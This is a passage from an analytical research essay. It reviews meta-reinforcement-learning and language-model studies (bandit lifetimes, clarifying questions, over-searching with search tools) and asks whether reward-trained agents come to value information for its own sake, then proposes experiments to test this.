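where $\hat\mu$ is the estimate after $n$ pulls. The $-n$ is the average loss from exploring. The second term is the average reward from the remaining $T-n$ pulls, when the agent earns $\mu$ per pull if its estimate is positive and 0 otherwise. This plan fixes $n$ in advance, so an agent that can give up early after bad results will do slightly better.

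Suppose $\sigma_p$ is 2 and there is no noise, so a single pull reveals $\mu$ exactly. That pull loses 1 on average. The risky arm is better in 31% of tasks, where it yields an average reward of 1.28 per pull. Averaged over all tasks, exploring once adds about 0.396 for each remaining step, so it changes the agent's total reward by $-1 + 0.396(T-1)$.

| Lifetime (steps) | Average gain from exploring once | β needed to explore anyway |
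| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.00 | 1.12 |
| 2 | −0.60 | 0.68 |
| 3 | −0.21 | 0.23 |
| 4 | +0.19 | – |
| 100 | +38.2 | – |

The last column counts only the 0.89 bits about which arm is better, because the exact value of $\mu$ would take infinitely many bits.

Exploring therefore increases reward only if the agent lives for at least four steps. An agent that trained for 100 steps but now has three should avoid the risky arm, provided it knows that it has only three. If it knows this and explores anyway, it loses 0.21 in reward, and one possible reason is that it values information for its own sake.

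Noise reduces the value of exploring. If $\sigma_l$ is 4, exploring is worthwhile only in lifetimes of about 18 steps or more, and the formula gives seven exploratory pulls for a lifetime of 100 steps. A narrower range of tasks has a much larger effect. With no noise but a $\sigma_p$ of 0.5, the risky arm is so rarely better that exploring is worthwhile only in lifetimes of at least 237 steps.

### What the trained networks did

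Lange and Sprekeler trained networks at several lifetimes and with many combinations of $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$. The networks' inputs were their last action, the reward that followed and a clock. They explored roughly where the formula implies exploring is worthwhile, and stayed with the safe arm elsewhere. They explored in a wider range of conditions when the lifetime was longer, as the formula predicts.

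The networks' good overall match with the formula is evidence that training on reward doesn't generally give them a strong preference for information. If it did, they should have explored under some conditions where exploring is not the best choice according to the formula. But the researchers compared each network with the formula at the lifetime it was trained on, just as Rentschler and Roberts retrained their agent for each block length. Training could therefore directly discourage exploring where it reduced reward. We can't infer from the match what a network does when exploring used to increase reward but no longer does.

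Near the boundary between the two regions, exploring and not exploring earn almost the same reward. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks on a task just inside the region where exploring is better. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. Some never tried the risky arm, while the others explored to varying degrees. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved similarly.

The training schedule may have contributed to this split. The discount factor rose from 0.4 to 0.999 during training. At 0.4, the later rewards from one exploratory pull in the noise-free example are worth 0.26, well below the 1 that the pull loses, so early training discouraged exploring at every lifetime. Some networks may have given up the risky arm then and later tried it too rarely to learn that it had become worthwhile. A term that favoured random choices worked against this, but Lange and Sprekeler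 reduced it as training continued. Whatever the cause, networks trained with the same reward on the same tasks developed opposite habits, so one or two networks are too few to support a claim about what reward produces.

### Bandits where exploring always loses

Lange and Sprekeler counted exploratory pulls by testing the networks on bandits in which the risky arm's mean was always −1. The safe arm was always better, so any pull of the risky arm was either exploration or a mistake. This method is sensible, but it may look like a test of whether networks pursue useless information, because exploring these bandits could never lead to a better choice.

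This test can't show whether the network values information for its own sake, because the network gets no sign that the bandits have changed. A network trained with a $\sigma_p$ of 2 has learned that the risky arm is better in 31% of tasks. With 100 steps left, trying that arm once is the right decision given everything the network has observed, even though the pull will lose 1. An agent that valued information only for the reward it brings would do the same. To distinguish the two kinds of agent, the test would need to include some sign that the risky arm is always worse, and the network would need to have learned what that sign means.

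### Three rewards in a grid

Lange and Sprekeler's second experiment used a 6-by-6 grid with three objects the agent could not see. The small reward was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of 5 places, and the large one could be in any of 11. Whenever the agent reached an object, it collected the reward and went back to its starting corner, so after finding a better object it could collect that larger reward again on every later trip.

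Networks trained with short lifetimes walked to the small reward repeatedly. Those trained with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those trained with the longest also searched for the large one. After finding the large reward, a network stopped searching and took a shorter route back to it, even if it had not yet found the medium reward. Near the end of its life, when it had no time for another trip to a distant object, it went to the small reward instead.

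An agent that values information only as a means to reward would do all of this. A network that strongly valued information about the grid for its own sake might have kept looking for the medium reward. But that search would have reduced its reward in training too, so the result puts a rough limit on how strongly the network values such information and does not rule out that it values it weakly.

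The researchers then tested the networks on lifetimes they had not trained on. Reward per step fell as the gap between the training and test lifetimes grew, in either direction. Networks trained on short lifetimes did badly in 100-step tests because they kept going to the small reward when they had plenty of time to explore and find something better.

*When Greedy Wins* found a related problem in language models trained on bandits of 50 pulls. It reports that their average performance held up well on bandits six times as long, but that they were more likely than untrained models to abandon a good arm early after a few poor payoffs and never return to it. The paper's example prompt lists each arm's pull count and average reward but not how many pulls remain, so a model could not have adjusted to the longer game from the start.

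The shorter tests are closer to our question. A network trained for a long lifetime should still be searching for the large reward when a shorter one ends, which could explain the lower reward. Lange and Sprekeler report the networks' reward in these tests but not where they went. The size of the drop is also hard to interpret, because searching takes up a larger share of a short lifetime, so even an ideal agent may earn less per step.

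### What the clock reveals

A network can respond to a shortened lifetime only if it receives information about the change. Lange and Sprekeler normally scaled the clock to run from −1 to 1, but they do not specify whether they scaled it to the training or the test lifetime. Suppose a network was trained on lifetimes of 100 steps and is tested on a lifetime of three. The clock would read −1, −0.98 and −0.96 if scaled to the training lifetime, as it would at the start of a long life, but −1, 0 and 1 if scaled to the test lifetime.

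Even the second clock wouldn't help with the first choice, because it reads −1 at the first step of every life, long or short. In the noise-free bandit, the agent has to decide at that step whether to explore, and it has already pulled the risky arm by the time the clock jumps to 0.

Binz and colleagues explain that a meta-trained network's training tasks serve as its prior. A network trained only on 100-step lifetimes should therefore act as if every lifetime lasts 100 steps. If it explores at the start of a three-step lifetime, the simplest explanation is that it is acting as if it has 99 more steps in which to use what it finds. Lange and Sprekeler themselves warn that poor performance at unfamiliar lifetimes can be a problem when an agent's exact lifetime is unknown.

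### Agents that know how many attempts remain

The experiment closest to what we need is in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team. The team trained an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world with partly hidden rules. For example, a rule might replace two objects with a new one when they came close together. AdA earned reward only while a stated goal was satisfied, such as holding a black cube. It had one to six attempts at each training task and kept its memory between attempts. Its inputs included the number of attempts remaining and the time until the last attempt.

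The team compared AdA's first-attempt scores on 1,000 unfamiliar tasks when it had one attempt and when it had eight. An agent that used its first attempt to prepare for later ones should score lower on that attempt when it has eight. The scores were almost identical, so AdA apparently did not adjust how much it explored to the number of attempts, or at least not in a way that affected its score.

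This could mean that AdA explored for the sake of later attempts even when there weren't any, but there are at least two more ordinary explanations. AdA had to discover the hidden rules to earn anything in its first attempt, so the exploration that was worthwhile with one attempt may have been enough for eight. The team also points out that training may have discouraged AdA from sacrificing early reward, because rewards in every attempt counted and later ones counted for less. In that case, AdA explored the right amount for one attempt but too little for eight.

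Scores are too indirect to distinguish between these explanations. A better test would record how often AdA leaves a solution that already earns reward to try another rule, and compare its last attempt with earlier ones. During the last attempt, trying another rule can increase reward only if it leads to a better solution before time runs out. There is some reason to expect AdA to be selective, because many training tasks included rules that destroyed objects it needed, so trying everything could make the goal impossible to reach.

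An agent told how much of its lifetime remains may not learn to use that information. Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied this in a different kind of meta-learning, where an outer search designs the rule by which new agents learn. They gave the rule two extra inputs, the agent's total training time and the fraction already used. One method, which improved the rule using only a short stretch of each agent's training, failed to produce a rule that adapted to the time available. An evolutionary search that scored each rule by agents' performance at the end of training succeeded. The rules it found varied the randomness of agents' behaviour over their lifetimes and worked better over a range of training times, including ones not used in the search.

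The failed method resembles the DeepMind team's second explanation for AdA, since in both, training gave too little weight to distant consequences. But Jackson and colleagues counted only performance at the end of training, so an agent lost nothing by exploring earlier. Their results show that training can fit exploration to the time available, but not whether an agent would give up reward for useless information.

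### Networks with one choice left

The horizon task also varies how long information stays useful, by giving people either one free choice or six. In *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Binz and Schulz (2022) trained networks on this task and compared them with data that Leah Somerville and colleagues had collected from 147 people aged 12 to 28.

Binz and Schulz studied how limited computational resources affect exploration. They trained each network to maximise reward while limiting its description length, roughly the information needed to store its weights. The limits ranged from 100 to 10,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This constraint favours simple networks but gives them no reward for learning about the arms.

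The networks chose the lesser-known arm more often when they had six choices left than when they had one. This effect was fairly large (η² = 0.20) and increased with description length, as it did with age in people. The networks also chose the arm that looked worse slightly more often in longer games, but this effect did not depend on description length. Since the networks responded to the number of choices, they must have received the game's length as an input or been trained separately for each length.

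The result is good evidence that reward alone can make networks seek information more when it is more useful, but weaker evidence that they stop when it is useless. Binz and Schulz focused on the difference between long and short games, which a constant taste for information would not change. Our question depends only on the short, one-choice games, where a network with such a taste would prefer the lesser-known arm when expected payoffs are equal.

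The networks also trained on the same distribution of games that the test used. They had therefore already played one-choice games, and training could directly discourage useless exploration in them. The simplest networks' weaker response is ambiguous too, since they may have explored too much in short games or too little in long ones.

In another experiment, Binz and Schulz trained networks on two-armed bandits of ten pulls each, then fitted their choices with a formula that included a weight on uncertainty. This weight averaged 0.23 in networks with description lengths of 1,000 nats or more. These networks behaved somewhat as if they received a bonus for uncertainty, though their training included none. But a purely instrumental agent would also favour the uncertain arm, because what it learns in a ten-pull game can improve its later choices, so this weight should not be treated as β.

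The effect of age on how people adjusted their exploration was about twice the effect of description length in the networks. Binz and Schulz suspected that people expected the payoffs to be noisier than they were, which would justify more exploration. Retraining the networks with 50% more noise narrowed the gap between the two effects but did not close it.

### The missing test

Some recent agents do keep working past the point where it helps. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared language models that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. On two tasks that models trained with a shorter horizon already handled well, models trained with a longer horizon worked longer and succeeded less often. In failed runs on one of these tasks, the agent often had a working program, noticed a small formatting problem, and then broke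 the program or got stuck making corrections. But these agents persisted in fixing things, which is no evidence that they value information for its own sake.

None of these studies runs the decisive test, which is to take a network trained where exploring increased reward, give it clear evidence that exploring no longer does, and record whether it still explores. They also do not give the network the answer in advance or, after training, increase the reward it must give up to explore.

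Lange and Sprekeler's bandit could be adapted for this purpose. The network would receive its lifetime as an input from the first step. It would also have a third option, an investment that subtracts 1 from its reward once and then adds 0.396 at every remaining step. In the noise-free version, the investment brings the same average gain as exploring but gives the network no information. During training, the investment would be available at all lifetimes, and the risky arm only at lifetimes of 20 steps or more. The network could then learn that a short lifetime leaves less time to recover an initial loss, without learning that exploring is useless in one.

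In the test, the network has three steps. Some tasks offer the investment and others offer the risky arm, and taking either loses 0.21 on average. A network that plans for three steps and values only reward should take neither. One that plans for more steps should take both. One that plans for three steps but has a β above 0.23 should take only the risky arm.

A network that starts every task with the risky arm out of habit would make the same choices as the curious one. As with the hint, the experimenter can tell the two apart by giving the answer in advance, this time by displaying the risky arm's exact mean before the first step in a form the network has learned to read in longer lives. If that mean is negative, only habit should lead the network to pull the arm.

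A second test would keep the lifetime familiar and add a penalty for exploring. With 20 steps left, exploring once gains about 6.5 on average, so an extra penalty of 7 on the first pull makes it a bad choice. The investment should carry the same penalty, so that a network that fails to account for it would both explore and invest.

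## Do language models keep asking and searching when the answers do not matter?

Language models get information mainly by asking the user a question or calling a search engine. Several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models to do one or the other, and some have counted how often a model asks or searches when it does not need to. To interpret those counts, we have to know what the training rewarded, because some methods reward the model for asking.

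### What the training rewards

The simplest methods reward only the outcome. Search-R1, which trains a model to use a search engine, rewards it based on whether its final answer exactly matches the correct one, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025). The survey also lists methods that reward searching itself, such as Pangu DeepDiver, which rewards extra search calls, and ReZero, which rewards retries.

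Methods that teach models to ask clarifying questions differ in the same way. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh et al., 2025) rewards a model for putting a clarifying question in the right format and for getting a high rating on the question from another language model. It gives no reward for completing the user's task, so its results can't show what task reward alone would produce.

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) reward accurate answers, but their method, CIGAsk, also adds two bonuses. The first depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, frozen model assigns to the correct answer. The second adds 0.3 when the model asks about a request that the dataset labels ambiguous, and subtracts 0.3 when it answers such a request without asking or asks about a clear one. Before this training, their 7-billion-parameter model never asked. Afterwards,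 partly because of the bonuses, it asked for clarification on about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones in a set of financial questions.

Other rewards are harder to classify. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed details from image descriptions and let a model ask a simulated user about them. They rewarded the model for the share of the missing details that its final description recovered. This rewards the outcome, but nearly every relevant fact the model learns also raises the reward. As with the logarithmic score for the two doors, we therefore can't use it to tell whether a model also values information for its own sake. Such a reward doesn't necessarily make a model ask more, though. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained model asked significantly fewer questions than the original and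 produced closer matches to the images people wanted. Some of the simulated users in training ran out of patience, so a wasted question could use up the chance to ask a better one.

CollabLLM, which Shirley Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, rewards a reply for its effects on simulated later turns of the conversation. Pranav M R and colleagues describe this kind of reward as a combination of task performance, efficiency and engagement. A question might raise engagement without helping with the task, so if a CollabLLM model asked needless questions about unambiguous requests, that would not show that rewarding task success alone leads to such questions.

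The most useful studies here reward the model for the outcome and subtract a fixed amount for each question it asks. The deduction gives the model a reason not to ask useless questions, while useful questions increase the reward only by improving the answer.

### Curiosity learned from people

All the models in these studies had already trained on human writing, which is full of people asking questions out of curiosity, politeness or boredom. A model that has learned to imitate such text may ask needless questions before it receives any reward for a task. Most of the models had also been trained to follow instructions and act as helpful assistants. If one of them asks a needless question after reinforcement learning, the habit or taste behind it may come from this earlier training, much as a language model's attraction to useless keys may come from text about games.

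Models differ in what they treat as worth finding out. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, showed 11 language models short arguments from public debates and asked whether each was worth pursuing for a given objective. One argument was that a multi-party system could make it harder to pass policies. When the objective was to oppose collectivism, two of the Llama models and the Gemma model gave probabilities of at least 0.97 that this argument was worth pursuing, while all three Qwen models gave probabilities at or near zero. Across all arguments and objectives, the correlation between two models' scores was usually between 0.2 and 0.6.

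De Lima and Yang did not train the models, so these differences existed before their study. The models judge differently what serves a stated objective, which is closer to having different expectations than to valuing information for its own sake. But two models that start with such different judgements could ask very different questions after identical training on reward.

Earlier training can also make models less likely to ask questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) cites several studies in which language models asked for clarification less often than people do and answered ambiguous requests by picking one interpretation. We therefore can't assume that a pretrained model starts out curious and has to be trained with reward to be less so.

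The obvious control is to give the same model the same test before and after reinforcement learning. If the model gives up more reward for useless answers afterwards, the training had an effect. But reward might have strengthened a preference the model had already learned from human text. To find out whether reward alone can create this preference, experimenters need networks without pretraining.

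### Asking which jacket

Khebour and Krishnaswamy studied a shopping assistant that has to work out which item a customer means. If the customer asks, "What size is that jacket?", the assistant sees a list of the items that "that jacket" could refer to, with their brands, prices, sizes and positions in the shop. It can name an item, which ends the episode, or ask about one property, such as the brand. A scripted customer always answers truthfully, and the assistant can ask at most three questions. Its reward is +1 for naming the correct item, −1 for a wrong one, and −0.1 for each question.

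About two thirds of the 2,483 test episodes listed only one possible item, so no question was needed. The table compares several versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. Results for the versions trained with reinforcement learning are averages over five runs.

| Version | Asked when one item was possible | Didn't ask when several were | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Told to answer immediately | 0% | 100% | 0.584 |
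| Untrained | 51.9% | 73.9% | 0.486 |
| Untrained, told to reason about ambiguity | 78.6% | 16.5% | 0.518 |
| Trained by imitation | 0% | 0% | 0.938 |
| Then trained by reinforcement (GRPO) | 0% | 0% | 0.926 |
| Imitation plus a reinforcement-trained chooser (BACE) | 0% | 0.1% | 0.940 |

Few of the untrained model's questions were attempts to find anything out, so its 51.9% does not show a strong tendency to ask for its own sake. The model was told only that it was a shopping assistant and should respond to the customer, and any reply that ended with a question mark counted as a question. In a separate set of 960 episodes, 368 first replies counted as questions. Of these, 234 were offers or follow-ups, such as asking whether the customer needed help with anything else, and only six asked which item the customer meant. In one reply, the assistant said it had added a black coat in size L to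 the cart and asked if there was anything else, and this was scored as a question about size.

The model that was told to reason about ambiguity asked even more often when there was only one possible item. A likely cause is the prompt, which described the list as having several candidates even when it had only one. A preference for information about the item can't explain the result, because the model could already see everything the customer might tell it.

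The imitation-trained model learned from examples written by a program that knew the correct item and asked only as many questions as it needed. The model asked no questions in episodes with only one possible item. This shows that a language model can learn when a question is unnecessary. Because the model learned by copying decisions, the result doesn't show what it would learn from reward.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy then tried several kinds of reinforcement learning, each starting from the imitation-trained model. With GRPO, a common method that compares several attempts at the same task, the model never asked a question when only one item was possible. Its errors were mostly asking too few questions. In one of the five runs, the model stopped asking second questions, and by the end it answered after one question in 84% of the episodes that needed two or more. When two items were still possible,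 guessing earned an average reward of zero, and one more question could have raised that to 0.9.

In BACE, the imitation-trained model stays frozen and writes one possible question and one possible answer at each turn. A separate network, trained on reward, chooses which of the two to use. In all five runs, over 99% of its decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one candidate remains.

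### Why the rule fits both motives

An agent that cares only about reward should follow that rule here. With two items left, a guess earns zero on average. A question that separates them raises this average by 1, far more than the 0.1 deducted for asking. With one item left, a question cannot improve the guess.

An agent that also values information should follow the same rule. With two items left, the question provides one bit, so an agent with information weight β gains

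$$1 + \beta - 0.1,$$

which is positive for any β above −0.9. With one item left, the question provides no bits, and the agent would lose 0.1 by asking whatever its β. A chooser with a β of 0 and one with a β of 5 would behave identically throughout such episodes. The rule does count against a fixed habit of asking, because the chooser stops as soon as there is nothing more to learn about which item the customer means.

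Along with the text, the chooser receives several numbers that describe which candidates the replies have left open. To test how these numbers affect its decisions, Khebour and Krishnaswamy recalculated them as if no reply had ruled anything out. The chooser changed its decision at 220 of 690 points in the conversations, and at 218 of those only one candidate was really left. It asked again because the recalculated numbers indicated that several candidates were still possible. When the researchers changed only the line of text that listed the remaining candidates, no decision changed.

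The chooser therefore bases its decisions on the numbers. But some of them measure uncertainty, such as the logarithm of the number of candidates left, and others measure the prospect of reward, such as the chance that a guess would be right. The researchers changed both kinds together, so we can't tell which kind affected the chooser's decisions. Changing each kind separately might show this, although the chooser would then receive combinations of numbers that never occurred in training.

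### Two jackets at the same price

We need cases where the assistant is still uncertain about something that no longer matters. One of the paper's episodes comes close. A customer asks what sizes a grey jacket comes in, and five of the eight candidates are the same jacket in the same two sizes. After the assistant asks for the brand, five candidates remain, apparently those copies, so it can already tell the customer the sizes. But the imitation-trained model and BACE both ask two more questions to find out which copy the customer is looking at. These questions aren't evidence of curiosity, because the assistant is rewarded for naming the exact copy. The GRPO-trained model stops with two candidates left, guesses, and gets a penalty of 1 for picking the wrong one.

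The missing test would change what earns the reward. Suppose a customer wants to know only the price of "that jacket". Two jackets fit the description, and both cost $80. The assistant earns +1 for the correct price and −1 for a wrong one, and still loses 0.1 for each question. It earns 1 if it answers immediately, or 0.9 and one bit of information if it first asks which jacket the customer means. An instrumental agent should answer immediately, and an agent with a β above 0.1 should ask.

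The existing chooser would probably ask, since two candidates remain. But its reward in training always depended on identifying the item, so it might ask simply because it expects this to be true again. The assistant would first need training in which the reward sometimes depends on the item and sometimes on the price. When the reward depends on the price, it should be able to ask only if the candidates' prices differ. If the prices are equal, it should have to answer without asking, so that it learns it can answer correctly without knowing which jacket the customer means. The test would then let it ask, for the first time, when the prices are equal.

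The experimenter also has to rule out later uses for the answer. A real customer who asks about a price may go on to buy the jacket, and a model trained on many conversations may prepare for that. The conversation should therefore end once the assistant states the price, and the assistant should have learned this in training. The assistant may also ask which jacket the customer means because asking is polite. To control for this, the experimenter can measure how much more often the assistant asks about the jacket than it asks a courtesy question that deducts the same 0.1 and reveals nothing, such as whether the customer is having a good day.

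Varying the number of jackets would help to separate the remaining motives. Suppose one question is enough to identify the jacket, and three assistants will each give up at most 0.10 to ask it when there are two jackets at the same price. The first has a β of 0.10. The second wrongly thinks there is a 10% chance that all the prices differ, and the third asks out of habit whenever the question deducts 0.10 or less. With $n$ jackets, the answer provides $\log_2 n$ bits. If the prices did differ, it would be worth $2 - 2/n$ in reward, because a guess would be right only once in $n$ times. The most that each assistant would give up is then:

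| Jackets at the same price | Terminal | Mistaken expectation | Habit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

If an assistant wants to know which jacket the customer means, it should also use other ways of finding out, such as checking a camera in the shop, and it should lose interest if the customer has already pointed to the jacket.

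Even CIGAsk's bonuses would be inconsistent in this case. The customer's reply would not make the correct price any more likely, so the bonus for a useful reply would be about zero. But if the dataset labelled the request ambiguous, the model would still earn 0.3 for asking. A model trained that way could therefore have learned directly from its reward to ask useless questions.

### Searching for answers that don't exist

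The evidence on search is larger in scale but less direct. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,188 questions, half of which had no definite answer. Some of the unanswerable questions asked about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?") and some rested on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"). Others left out an essential detail, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" means the country or the American state. The correct response to these questions is to abstain, which includes pointing out the problem or asking for the missing detail.

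The researchers tested nine models with and without a search tool, which the models could use up to ten times per question. On average, the models correctly answered 55.5% of answerable questions without search and 68.8% with it. They correctly abstained on an average of 54.7% of unanswerable questions without search and 47.7% with it.

Hermes3-3B, a small model, accounts for most of the fall. It abstained correctly on 60.8% of unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The paper's figures for the other eight models give an average fall of only about 2.5 percentage points, and Kimi-K2 abstained correctly slightly more often with search. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be different in current systems.

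Xie and colleagues also calculated the average cost of each correct response. They counted one unit for each token the model generated, a quarter of a unit for each token it read, and 500 units for each search. With search, the cost for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 722 to 1,020 units per correct response. Setting the model to reason for longer raised it further:

| Reasoning effort (o4-mini) | Answerable questions right | Correct abstentions | Cost per correct response |
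| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 74.1% | 46.6% | 517 |
| Medium | 74.3% | 46.2% | 1,003 |
| High | 74.6% | 45.4% | 1,492 |

The cost nearly tripled with almost no change in accuracy. But longer reasoning generates more tokens even if the model searches no more often, so we can't tell from this measure how much of the increase came from searching. A more direct comparison varied the maximum number of searches from 0 to 19. As the limit rose, o4-mini's accuracy on answerable questions improved greatly with the first search and levelled off after about seven, while its correct abstentions kept falling and the cost kept rising. The model often kept searching past the point where searches helped on average.

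### Why free searches prove nothing

If training rewards only correct answers and does not penalize searches, we should expect some useless searching under every motive we have considered. Suppose a search helps with 30% of questions and makes no difference to the rest. A model that always searches gets the same reward as one that searches only for that 30%, so training does not favor the more selective model. An instrumental model might therefore search every time, and so might a model that values information for its own sake, acts from habit or wrongly expects every search to help.

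A reward for correct answers can also discourage abstaining. If a model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than answering "I don't know". Training on answerable questions with this reward gives a model an incentive to keep looking for something to offer as an answer. Xie and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often rewards the final outcome and that this encourages longer reasoning. But they did not train the models themselves, so their experiment can't show how much of the searching came from that reward.

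A search can return misleading text that makes the answer worse and lowers the reward, so training puts some pressure against searching. This pressure may be too small to matter if most searches help or do no harm.

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search, rewarding it only for its final answer. By the 50th training step, it searched at least once in nearly every attempt. As training continued, the share of searches it made after it already had enough evidence to answer rose to about half.

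Because searching increased during this training, human text can't be the whole explanation. The searching may also be less wasteful than it looks. The model could answer 12.7% of the questions without searching at step 100 and 24.3% at step 300. A model that always searched at least once would therefore have needed to for at least three quarters of the questions. The searches it made after it had enough evidence are a clearer sign of waste, but they didn't reduce its reward.

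### Adding a price for searches

When Tang and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each search, the model searched much less, but it also answered fewer questions correctly than with outcome reward alone. Its training collapsed around step 250. They attribute this mainly to the model skipping searches it needed.

A fixed penalty for each search can eliminate useful searches along with useless ones, regardless of why the model makes them. Similarly, a large penalty for requesting hints can make an agent stop requesting them before it has learned to use them.

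SAAS, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, tries to penalise only the searches that the model doesn't need:

1. First, it trains the model on answer quality alone until performance stops improving.
2. It then has the model attempt each question several times with the search tool and several times without it.
3. If enough of the attempts without search succeed, it penalises every search the model makes for that question.
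4. If only attempts with search succeed, it finds the smallest number of searches in any successful attempt and penalises only searches beyond that number.
5. It applies these penalties only when the final answer is completely correct, so the model can't gain by giving a bad answer without searching.

The table compares a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way with one trained by Search-R1, which rewards only the answer. The benchmarks are ordered by how often the model could answer without searching before it was trained.

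| Benchmark | Correct without search, before training | Searches per question, Search-R1 | Searches per question, SAAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 55.7% | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Bamboogle | 40.0% | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| HotpotQA | 28.3% | 1.19 | 0.96 |
| Natural Questions | 28.2% | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 25.7% | 1.43 | 1.18 |
| PopQA | 16.9% | 1.26 | 1.01 |
| MuSiQue | 8.8% | 1.38 | 1.30 |

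SAAS halved the number of searches on TriviaQA, where the model could already answer the most questions without searching, and barely changed it on MuSiQue, where it could answer the fewest. Its average accuracy was 48.7%, compared with 42.9% for Search-R1, so the reduction did not come from giving up on questions. The two methods differ in more than the search penalty, so we can't attribute the whole difference to it. Still, a penalty can evidently cut searching a lot without making the answers worse.

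SAAS identifies the searches the model didn't need and penalises only those. This should reduce useless searching whether it comes from habit, mistaken expectations or a taste for information, so a drop in searching wouldn't explain why the model had been searching.

### Responding to a stated price

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model that can adjust to different penalties for asking questions and giving longer answers. Each conversation begins with a question that may be ambiguous, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's team or the women's. The model can answer one interpretation, answer several at once, or ask which one the user means. The prompt gives the penalty for each clarifying question and for each word of the final answer. The model's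 reward is the accuracy of its answer, from 0 to 100, minus the total penalty.

The researchers generated many conversations for each question under various penalties. For each penalty, they found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across the question's possible meanings, then trained the model on the best conversations that followed that sequence. Without averaging across meanings, the model could be trained on lucky guesses, which would teach it not to ask.

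After training, the model adjusted its behaviour to the stated penalties and earned more reward. Models given only instructions and examples did not, even when they reasoned step by step about which action would earn the most. An untrained model that keeps asking when the penalty is high may therefore just be failing to use the penalty stated in its prompt. Before experimenters interpret its questions as a sign that it values information for its own sake, they should check that it responds to the penalty when the answer does matter.

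The trained model asks less as the penalty for asking rises, which rules out a fixed habit of asking, but it may still value information somewhat for its own sake. Suppose a question would raise expected accuracy by 20 points. A model that values the answer only for improving accuracy should ask if the penalty is 15 points, but not if it is 25. A model that also valued the answer itself at 10 points would ask in both cases and stop at 30. Because both models ask less as the penalty rises, distinguishing them requires measuring the exact penalty at which they stop.

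Li and colleagues report figures that give a rough estimate of how much this model over-asks. They compare it with an oracle that chooses, in hindsight, the actions with the highest estimated reward. On the financial questions, the model asked for clarification on 42.9% of ambiguous requests, and the oracle on 43.5%. On clear requests, the model asked 20.6% of the time, about five percentage points more than the oracle's 15.6%. The model had to judge ambiguity without hindsight, so ordinary mistakes could explain the difference. The figures make a strong preference for asking unlikely, but they don't rule out a weak one.

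The data that Berant and colleagues used could also support a version of the same-price test. Each ambiguous question comes with its possible meanings and the correct answer for each. Experimenters could select or write questions whose meanings all have the same answer, tell the model the answer, and see what it would still give up to learn which meaning the user intended.

### New prices and new tasks

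If penalties only suppressed searching in familiar situations, models might still search too much in new ones. Some evidence suggests that models learn something more general. Berant and colleagues' model also adjusted its behaviour to penalties it had not seen in training. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews other studies of transfer, including one in which a model trained with different search budgets also improved under new budgets.

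Transfer to new kinds of task is less certain. Huang and colleagues describe CoBRA, a method that compares a model's results with and without a tool and uses the difference to teach it when to search. Its developers tested it on unfamiliar questions that required the tool, so a good result shows that the model still searches when it should, but not that it stops when searching is useless. Another study in the review found that search strategies learned with one search engine worked less well with others. Tang and colleagues tested SAAS on seven benchmarks, but all of them contain factual questions, and a search might help with any that the model can't answer from memory.

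Huang and colleagues say that predicting the value of information before the model has seen it is an open problem, particularly when prices and the quality of sources change. An agent that seeks information only to get reward needs this ability to avoid useless searches. If a model searches too much on a new kind of task, the most likely explanation may be that it can't yet tell which searches will help.

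None of these studies takes a model that has learned to adjust its searching to a penalty, makes the answer irrelevant to its reward, and keeps the penalty in place. The penalty has to remain during the test because even a model that values information only as a means to reward might search more without it.
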